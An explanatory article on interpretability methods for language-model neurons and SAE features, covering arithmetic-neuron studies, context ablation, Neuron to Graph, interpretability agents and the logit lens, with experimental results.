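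The model still solved most of the fitting problems, for two reasons. Some neurons did not fire on problems that fitted their rule, so removing them made no difference there. Each problem also fits several rules, and the neurons for the remaining rules still supported the correct answer.

A second experiment addressed this by removing neurons for many rules at once. For each problem, the researchers removed the neurons that best matched the rules it satisfied. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. Both groups consisted of important arithmetic neurons, so the difference means the labels must contain information about which problems each neuron helps to solve. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

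The researchers compared 50 problems Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so missing rules didn't explain the mistakes. However, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

### Separate neurons for separate digits

Many of the rules concern individual digits, such as whether the result has a 6 in the tens place. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether separate groups of neurons handle units, tens and hundreds. They sorted problems by the pair of digits being added in one position. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units place. In effect, this reduces the large grid to a 10-by-10 grid for each digit position. They assigned a neuron to a position's group if its activation reliably distinguished the cells of that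 position's grid.

The researchers tested the groups of neurons by swapping activations between problems. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. When they replaced the units neurons' activations on the first problem with those from the second, only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573.

In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced the exact intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The digit positions are therefore partly separate, but the groups don't fully control them. The groups were also large. For addition in Llama 3 8B, they covered 60.3% of the neurons in an average layer, so we can learn little about an individual neuron from its membership. These experiments used only problems without carrying.

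### An addition module for numbers, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, identified a much smaller group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These neurons help with ordinary addition and with questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into unrelated addition prompts, the model gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (such as 114 instead of 14) more than 60% of the time.

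The module represents numbers by their remainders. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 2 when divided by 5, and 7 when divided by 10. Each remainder is a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and the circle's period is the number of steps in a full turn. To add 6 and 8, the module works on each circle separately:

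- Period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- Period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- Period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

Circles with periods of 20, 50 and 100 help to distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other numbers that have the same remainders.

Feucht and colleagues plotted heatmaps of the neurons with the starting month, day or hour on one axis and the amount to add on the other. Llama's neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two readings of its input, so the researchers plotted the two readings separately. In one neuron with a period of 5, the first reading was active when the starting hour was a multiple of five, which made horizontal stripes. The second was active when the number of hours to add was 1, 6, 11 and so on, which made vertical stripes. The neuron's activation is therefore large mainly where the stripes cross, in a regular grid of dots. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs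 between their readings in this way.

Multiplication is useful here because of a trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the positions of two numbers on a circle, products of their coordinates can give the position of their sum. The real neurons follow this formula only approximately. Several neurons with the same period compute the sum together, each adding its own output vector, and the total points to roughly the right place on the circle.

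The researchers tested the module by zeroing the 28 neurons, and then by zeroing all the other neurons in layer 18 instead.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
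| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks, but both tests left all the other layers intact. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute. With only the 28 neurons left in the layer, most new addition errors involved large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods.

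The results of a smaller knock-out matched the heatmaps especially well. Two of the neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing just those two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

### Operand plots for learned features

The same grids work for learned features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) adopted them from Nikankin and colleagues to study addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and called them operand plots. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. As with SAE features, one plot per feature is enough.

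Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded activations on the equals sign. For 36 + 59, some features represented the approximate size of the sum and others its last digit. One feature activated when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. Its heatmap is a grid of dots. They call this a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. An approximate sum of 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

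The model needs intermediate features like this one because a single step can't produce a feature that detects only a particular sum. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive. Adding the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 gives the same result as adding the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for the first two problems, it must also fire for at least one of the other two, so it can't respond only to sums of 5. If a feature's plot shows a clean diagonal line, earlier parts of the model must have combined the numbers.

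To test the pathways, the researchers suppressed selected features by reversing the sign of their activations. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the units digit changed as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The results support separate pathways for size and last digit, but they don't show that the model follows an exact procedure.

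With learned features, it is also unclear whether the plot describes the model or the transcoder. The researchers acknowledged that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important periodic ones could be artefacts.

### One mechanism at two levels

For addition, the "bag of heuristics" and the account based on digit groups and an addition module mostly describe the same mechanism at two levels, although the first suggests unrelated rules and the second an organised method.

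A neuron tuned to a position on a circle will look like a simple rule in a heatmap. Suppose a neuron fires when $\cos(2\pi(s - 65)/T)$ is above 0.8, where $s$ is the sum and $T$ is the period. With a period of 100, it fires for sums from 55 to 75 and again from 155 to 175. On a grid with sums below 150, its label would be "result between 55 and 75". With a period of 10, it fires for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, which looks like a rule about the last digit. The two neurons differ only in their period, even though their labels sound unrelated.

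The layers also suggest that the model calculates the result in earlier layers and uses it in later ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that MLP layers 14 to 18 of the model they traced build a representation of the sum from circular components. Layers 19 to 27 read this representation and promote the answer. Their evidence concerns addition, but the layer-24 subtraction neuron in Llama 3 8B fits the same pattern. It fires for both 200 - 35 and 260 - 95, which both equal 165. Exchanging the second numbers gives 105 and 225, both outside its range. A neuron with a single reading of the two separate numbers couldn't behave like this. A gated neuron has more freedom because it multiplies two readings, but the simplest explanation is that it reads a result that earlier layers have already calculated. The rule "150 to 180" would then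 describe how the model uses a result it has already obtained from the circular components.

Some disagreement remains about how much of the computation the organised method covers. Ameisen and colleagues found important features, such as those for sums beginning with a particular digit, that don't fit a description based on circles. To change the model's answer by editing the circles directly, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times larger than normal, which is why Goodfire describes its account as incomplete. Feucht and colleagues also tested only addition, while Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations, which use partly different neurons. "Unrelated rules" is probably too strong a description of addition, but there is less evidence of a shared method for multiplication and division.

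### What the grid leaves out

A grid varies two things and keeps everything else the same, so a neuron's label may apply only to one way of writing the problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller models by presenting the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared near the top of all three lists. They then fixed the other neurons in the later layers at their average activations. With lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the model still did addition and subtraction almost as well as before.

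They also took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The later parts of the model can therefore use these activations regardless of the original format. But the activations may already contain the answer, so the result doesn't prove that the model calculates it the same way in both formats.

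The neurons' labels changed more than their importance did. Naganna and colleagues sorted the rules into families, such as ranges or remainders of the result. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%. This measure overstates the change, because a neuron loses a label if its overlap with a rule falls from 0.61 to 0.59. A more lenient measure, the fraction of families assigned in either of two formats that were assigned in both, averaged 0.75. Many neurons seem to keep part of their role, but a label from a symbolic grid may not fully describe the same neuron in a word problem.

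Grids of arithmetic prompts also exclude almost all the text that a model normally processes. Ameisen and colleagues say that operand plots describe their features completely only within the range of problems plotted. When Anthropic's researchers looked at ordinary text, they found the feature for 6 plus 9 in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995, and replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. The feature was doing the same addition in a context that the grid didn't include. A polysemantic neuron could have an unrelated role in ordinary text, and an arithmetic grid wouldn't show it.

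## Editing the text to find what drives an activation

A token heatmap shows where a unit fires, but not why. If a feature fires on a dollar sign, the cause could be the sign itself, the word before it or a formula ten words earlier. An input grid can separate these causes, but only for the few properties a researcher chose in advance. In context ablation, the researcher deletes tokens from a passage on which the unit fires and measures how the activation changes.

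### Deleting one token at a time

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a token on which the unit fires, and cut off all the text after it.
2. Record the unit's activation on that token, which is now the last one.
3. Delete one earlier token, run the model on the shortened text, and record the activation on the last token again.
4. Put the deleted token back and repeat step 3 for each of the other earlier tokens.
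5. Shade each token by the change that its deletion caused.

If $a(x)$ is the activation on the last token of text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, the shade of token $i$ represents

$$\Delta_i = a(x_{-i}) - a(x)$$

A negative value means that token $i$ helped activate the unit. The result looks like a token heatmap, but here a dark token affects the unit's activation at a single later position.

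### The dollar-sign feature

In July 2023, the interpretability researcher Logan Riggs applied context ablation and several other tests to one SAE feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the activations of the 2,048 neurons in one MLP layer. Riggs picked a feature that a second, separately trained autoencoder had also learned, with an almost identical direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.99). This match makes the feature less likely to be an accident of training.

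In 500,000 tokens of text, the feature activated most strongly on dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language that puts each formula between two dollar signs. It fired on the opening sign but not the closing one.

In one passage ending in "all $", the feature's activation on the last dollar sign was 5. Deleting an earlier ")$", which closed another formula, reduced this to 3.5. Deleting "where", "let" or "for" also reduced the activation, while deleting "all" had no effect. No deletion raised it by more than 0.08. The activation therefore depended on earlier evidence of mathematical writing as well as the dollar sign itself.

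Riggs then looked at examples from across the activation range. Most were still LaTeX, but the feature also fired very weakly, at 0.14, on the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". Riggs wrote new inputs to test whether the feature might respond to all dollar signs, but more strongly to mathematical ones. Adding the word "sold" sharply lowered the activation, and adding mathematical words raised it.

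Riggs also ran a more systematic test, putting every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, in front of "for all $". The tokens that raised the activation most were ones that close a LaTeX formula. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and those that lowered it most were related to money. This is better evidence than a few handwritten sentences because Riggs didn't choose the words. The results of a similar test with the word "tree" also fit the interpretation. But when Riggs ran each vocabulary token by itself, only the most activating one made sense. A text of one token is unlike almost everything in the training data, so the other results are hard to interpret.

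The feature's effects on the output were less clear. Subtracting its contribution while the model ran seemed to affect only LaTeX-related tokens, making some more likely and others less likely. The logit lens showed nothing meaningful, possibly because the feature works mainly by influencing later layers, which the logit lens ignores.

Riggs also checked whether the autoencoder had just copied a single neuron to make the dollar-sign feature. Three neurons had activations above 0.5 in all of the feature's top ten examples, and 60 were above the 80th percentile of their own ranges. Depending on the cut-off, the feature's direction involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred. Riggs compared this with another autoencoder that seemed to have learned to copy its input, in which most features had a correlation above 0.3 with only one neuron. The dollar-sign feature was clearly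 a combination of neurons, but it was an unusually interesting example and so may not be typical.

### Features that depend on earlier words

In a follow-up, Riggs trained autoencoders on the residual stream of a Pythia model and found features with clearer links to context. One responded to text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. These texts begin with "Q:" and two line breaks in the training data, and deleting the "Q" greatly reduced the feature's activation much later in the text. Another feature fired on surnames, and deleting the first name cut its activation by about half.

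Context matters much less for some features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features in one layer of a widely used set of autoencoders. Ablating the context may have little effect on such a feature, which is also informative. Riggs's experiments, however, used passages of only 25 tokens, so they couldn't detect any influence from further back.

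### When deletion misleads

Deleting the last token changes which token's activation is measured. When Riggs deleted the final dollar sign from "all $", the last token became "all", on which the feature had an activation of 0. The heatmap therefore showed the dollar sign in its darkest red, for a change of −5. This change is the difference between activations on two different tokens, whereas every other shade shows the difference for the same token in two contexts.

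Deletion also shifts the remaining tokens. One of Riggs's features fired at the beginning and end of a text's first sentence, and deleting the first word had no effect on it. Riggs suggested this was because the second word became the first.

Deleting a word may also make the text ungrammatical, as when "is" is cut from "Dave is a really good friend". If a unit's activation then falls, the cause could be the missing word or the broken grammar.

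The most serious problem is redundancy. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on a dollar sign if either "let" or "where" comes before it. If the text contains both words, deleting either one alone leaves the activation at 5, so both words look unimportant in the heatmap.

| Words left before the dollar sign | Activation if either word is enough | Activation if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| "let" and "where" | 5 | 5 |
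| only "let" | 5 | 0 |
| only "where" | 5 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

If both words are necessary, however, deleting either one removes the whole activation, so the changes add up to −10 for a unit that was only at 5. Deleting tokens in pairs would distinguish the two cases, but it takes many more runs, since a 25-token passage has 24 earlier tokens, which form 276 pairs. This test would also fail if three words were interchangeable.

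### Replacing words and building graphs

Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the other tokens in place. The cleanest replacement produces a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under test. For the dollar-sign feature, a researcher could compare "solved for $" with "sold for $". However, a change in activation may come from the new word's meaning or from the loss of the old word.

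Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this kind of editing for every neuron in a six-layer model. For each neuron, their program took passages from its 20 top-activating examples and did the following:

1. It found the token with the highest activation, and added earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reached at least half of its original value.
2. It replaced each remaining context token with a padding token, a filler with no meaning, and measured what fraction of the activation disappeared.
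3. It replaced each important token with likely alternatives from DistilBERT, a small model that predicts missing words, and kept the new texts that still produced at least half the activation.
4. It merged the results into a graph of activating tokens and the context they need.

The first step partly solves the redundancy problem. If either "let" or "where" is enough on its own to drive the activation, the program stops adding context when it reaches the nearer word, and the second step shows that this word matters. The program misses the other word unless it appears in another passage or among DistilBERT's suggestions.

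One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron. Foote and colleagues also searched the graphs for tokens that appeared both as context and as activating tokens, and found a neuron that fired on repeated sequences, whatever the tokens were.

A graph can also predict where its neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues built graphs from half of each neuron's examples and tested them on the other half, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared the graphs with two simple lists, one of activating tokens without context and one of activating tokens with the five preceding tokens, which had to match exactly. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were correct, and recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted.

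| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Tokens without context | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Exact five-token context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs struck a better balance than either list, but they were much less accurate in later layers, partly because later neurons depend on more context. When Foote and colleagues gradually shortened the text before the activating token, activations in later layers needed much longer passages to reach full strength. Later neurons also respond to more abstract properties, which a graph of exact tokens can't represent. All the test passages came from the top 20 examples, so the scores don't measure accuracy on weaker activations.

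Gao and colleagues applied the same method to SAE features. The graphs worked better, as measured by the language model's prediction loss, for autoencoders with more total features and fewer active at once.

### Estimating influence without editing

Editing requires a new run for every change. A gradient estimates the influence of all the tokens at once, by calculating how much a tiny change in each token's input vector would change the unit's activation. But gradients fail on redundant words too. Let $u$ and $v$ equal 1 when "let" and "where" are present and 0 when they are absent, and suppose the activation is

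$$a(u, v) = 5 \min(1, u + v)$$

With both words present, a small reduction in either leaves the activation at 5, so both gradients are zero. This is called saturation. Integrated gradients avoid it by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

If the baseline has neither word, the gradient for each word is 5 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each word scores 2.5 and the two scores sum to the full activation. *GrAInS* (2025) compared several gradient methods for choosing influential tokens and found integrated gradients the most reliable, but it measured influence on the model's output rather than on a single unit.

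The weak point of this method is the baseline, the input that replaces the original text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models have no input that means "no information here". They never learned to treat a padding token or a vector of zeros that way, so their response to one may be arbitrary. The same objection applies to the padding tokens in Neuron to Graph. The model in the 2026 paper avoids the problem because it was also trained to predict masked tokens, which gave the mask a learned meaning.

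For features of an attention layer's output, researchers can split the activation among the earlier positions that the layer read from. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for a feature at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contributions came from "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), while "Dave" contributed 0.11. But earlier layers had already copied information about Dave to the position of "is". The method shows which positions the layer read from, not necessarily which words originally supplied the information.

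### Context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2

Some units respond to a style or subject spread over a whole passage, so deleting any one word barely changes their activation. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by calculating each word's influence from the model's weights.

An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. It gives each token a score, then divides by the sum of all the scores. This sum normally makes a word's influence depend on every other word in the text. Gibson identified six heads that spread their attention widely and for which the sum varied little between ordinary texts. It was therefore possible to measure the sums once, on a single "calibration text", and treat them as constants. The six heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron $j$ is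 then approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight for position $i$, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from the token at that position. Calculating $c_j$ for every token in the vocabulary shows which words push the neuron up or down, and Gibson used this to find hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text. For neuron 704, the highest contributions came from words such as "favour", "Labour", "BBC" and "whilst", and the lowest from words such as "color", "center", "mom" and "gotten". The neuron separates Commonwealth from American English, and Gibson found it even though it had not fired on the calibration text.

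To test the approximation, Gibson measured the heads' real contribution at each position after replacing the token there with "the". This kept the measured token the same, which avoids the problem with Riggs's final dollar sign. Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the real and predicted contributions was 0.95. The approximation was worse for texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. For example, it consistently underestimated a religion neuron's input on Bible text.

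The correlation covers only what six heads contribute to a neuron's input, so other influences could still change whether it fires. The method is also limited to the first layer. Gibson notes that it would be harder to apply to models that use rotary position embeddings, a common way of representing word order.

### Agents that write their own tests

Since 2025, researchers have had language models propose explanations, write inputs to test them, read the activations and revise them. The tests often correct labels that are too broad. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that Neuronpedia's method had labelled as English contractions ending in "n't". Their agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it detected "can't". The agent also tested a feature labelled as locks in multithreaded code and confirmed that "He turned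 the lock on the door" did not activate it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also used sentences similar to a feature's activating examples to expose labels that were too broad.

Agents have also extended Riggs's vocabulary test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, placed 255,994 tokens after the marker that starts a text, and one feature in Gemma-2 2B responded to none of them. After their agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". With single tokens alone, the feature would have looked dead. This kind of search processed 87% less text than scanning Neuronpedia's corpus when studying one feature, but 86% more when studying 100. The agent ran separate follow-up searches for individual features, while one corpus scan covers them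 all.

It is less clear how much better the resulting explanations are. Han and colleagues asked a model to write sentences from each explanation and counted how many strongly activated the feature. Their agent beat Neuronpedia's method in all 12 combinations of model and layer, by as much as 67% to 12%, but they tested only ten features in each. Its advantage in predicting activations on existing text was much smaller. On a test that mixed sentences that should activate the feature with similar ones that shouldn't, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 91% and Han's scored 78%. Both agents revise their explanations using tests much like the ones that produce these scores, which probably gives them an advantage.

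*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested each explanation on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that ran the agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because up to four revisions competed against one original. With four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time.

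In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found no improvement. On 27 features, their agent averaged 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi, a standard tool that writes a label from a set of examples without running experiments. Human experts who could test their own prompts averaged 68%. The scores measure how well a language model can use an explanation to predict where a feature fires, which may penalise careful descriptions. One expert wrote that a feature fired on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That explanation scored 59% at identifying activating sentences, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

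## Reading a unit's effect from the model's weights

Editing the input shows what activates a neuron or feature, but not how the activation changes the model's predictions. Researchers can estimate part of that effect without running the model on any text, using a calculation called the logit lens. Multiplying a unit's vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the unit directly promotes or suppresses.

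### From a vector to a list of tokens

The logit lens was first a way to read the whole residual stream. In 2020, as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, a writer known as nostalgebraist applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For the vector $v$ of a single unit, the same calculation is

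$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, LayerNorm is the normalisation step before it, and $w$ contains one score for each token, called its logit weight. The vector $v$ is the value vector for a neuron, or the feature direction for an SAE feature in the residual stream. If the autoencoder was trained on neuron activations, the researcher first multiplies the feature direction by the MLP's output weights. Finally, the researcher ranks the tokens by score.

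Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) after normalisation, and the vocabulary has three tokens with output vectors (1, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). The logit weights are then 2.2, 1.2 and −0.6. If the tokens were equally likely before, an activation of 1 changes their probabilities from 33% each to 70%, 26% and 4%. The second token becomes less likely although its logit weight is positive, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

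Some lists have an obvious theme. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) shows a feature in Gemma-2 9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another feature's list is mostly "ex" in different spellings, so its theme is a string of letters.

The whole distribution of a feature's logit weights can also be informative. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) sorted features by the spread, asymmetry and extreme values of their distributions. Some features promote a particular class of tokens. Others, called "partition features", weakly promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half, depending on the tokens' capitalization and spaces. A list of ten tokens from a partition feature would not show this pattern.

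A token can also have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the output matrix to split each token's score into contributions from features that several tokens share. In one small model, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" after the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Features related to software defects contributed most to the gap.

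### Why one layer is the easy case

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after the MLP layer. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a single number computed from the whole stream. Apart from this rescaling, a feature's contribution to each logit is its activation multiplied by the logit weight, so the logit lens is nearly exact. The same reasoning applies to MLP neurons in the last layer of a deeper model.

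Most of the Arabic-script feature's logit weights were close to zero, but a small group of tokens, made up of Arabic characters and the fragments from which the tokeniser builds them, had much higher weights. Many of the top tokens for the neuron whose activations most resembled the feature's were Russian or Korean, and the neuron's weights for Arabic tokens were only slightly positive overall.

Bricken's group also compared the feature with its counterpart in the second model. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, but the two models' weights for other tokens were largely unrelated. The researchers suspect that most of these smaller weights are interference from superposition. If so, the tokens at the top of a ranked list may be meaningful while those just below them are noise.

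Even an accurate logit weight can overstate a feature's importance. The feature may activate too weakly to make a difference, or only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. The ablation experiment described earlier suggests that neither problem applied here, because removing the feature made Arabic tokens less likely.

### What the logit lens misses in deep models

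In a deeper model, a unit's vector can affect the output in two ways. The residual stream carries it directly to the output matrix, and later layers read it and write new vectors in response. The logit lens measures only the direct effect. A feature in an early layer may mainly help later layers recognise a name. The tokens it directly promotes are then weak evidence of its role.

Liu and Deng measured how often the logit lens gives a coherent result at each layer. They counted a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set the threshold for each measure at its median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so the percentage of semantic features in each layer depends on that choice. Moving the thresholds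 barely changed the pattern across layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the earliest layers passed, compared with more than 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng then replaced the feature direction with the encoder vector, and the output matrix with the input embeddings, to find the tokens that each feature detects. The pass rate was then very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model, so many early features are clearly related to tokens in the model's input.

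In the Gemma-2 models, pass rates were high in the first and last layers and lower in between. These models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, and their features' encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned. A coherent token list for an early-layer Gemma feature may therefore show what the feature detects, even if it has little direct influence on the output.

Liu and Deng checked the readings against the model's behaviour by setting semantic features to zero, one at a time, on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each with a non-semantic feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a vector of similar length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the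 comparison features. This is good evidence that a coherent list identifies tokens the feature affects, at least where the feature is strongly active. A feature without a coherent list may still have a large effect on something else.

One such effect is on attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions, which determines where it reads from. Multiplying a feature direction by the head's query or key weights shows how the feature changes those vectors. By this measure, features influenced the next attention layer most in the middle of the model, where fewer of Gemma's features had coherent token lists.

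### Correcting for the later layers

Early layers may also represent a concept in a different direction from the one the output matrix uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. The lens multiplies a vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ before applying the usual normalisation and output matrix. $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions. The results therefore include tokens the model may produce later, as well as the next one.

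Even with the correction, results in roughly the first third of the model were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. An average over many contexts can also miss an effect that occurs in only a few. *Sparse Readout Prism* adds that the text used to fit such a lens can influence which tokens it returns. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce the method's success on GPT-2, an older model.

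*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related method for individual SAE features. The method combines the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens the feature promotes, and includes effects that pass through later layers. It produced coherent token lists for some features that were uninterpretable with the ordinary logit lens.

### Descriptions based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to turn a unit's effect on the output into a written description. The first, VocabProj, gives a language model the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens from the logit lens and asks it to describe what they have in common. The other, TokenChange, measures the effect by running the model:

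1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, and record the logits at every position.
2. Repeat the runs with the unit's activation fixed at a high value.
3. Average the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages.
4. Ask a language model to describe the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

TokenChange includes the responses of later layers, which VocabProj ignores. But it activates the unit in passages where the unit would normally be inactive, and averaging over passages can hide an effect that depends on context.

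Both methods take much less computation than searching a corpus for top-activating examples. For all the MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, searching 25,000 short passages would take about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

The researchers tested the descriptions with the steering task described earlier, in which a judge model matches a description to one of three sets of text. They produced each set by steering a feature at two positive and two negative strengths while the model continued three openings, such as "I think". For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time with TokenChange descriptions, about as often as with VocabProj descriptions and more often than with descriptions based on top-activating examples.

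A second test measured how well a description predicts what activates the feature. A language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for two other sets of features.

| Basis of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP features: input test | Llama: steering test | GPT-2 Small, residual-stream features: input test | GPT-2: steering test |
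|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| One description from all the evidence | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

In these cases, VocabProj did no better than top-activating examples on the steering test, so its advantage in Gemma doesn't hold for every model. Most differences between single methods on the steering test are within the margin of error (two to three points either way). Combining the methods gave the best result on every test. A single description written from all the evidence was best at predicting activations, while joining the three descriptions was best for steering in Llama and about as good in GPT-2.

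On the input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored much higher, at 86% with top-activating examples and 71% with VocabProj. The test is easier for neurons to pass, so these scores don't show that neurons are easier to describe. An SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails, but a neuron's average activation almost always differs slightly between the two groups, so even a meaningless description would pass about half the time.

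Combining input and output evidence helps because the two often describe different aspects of a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from top-activating examples and from VocabProj for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For another 23%, the output description was more general. For a further 23%, each described a different aspect and the combination made sense, as with a feature that responded to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

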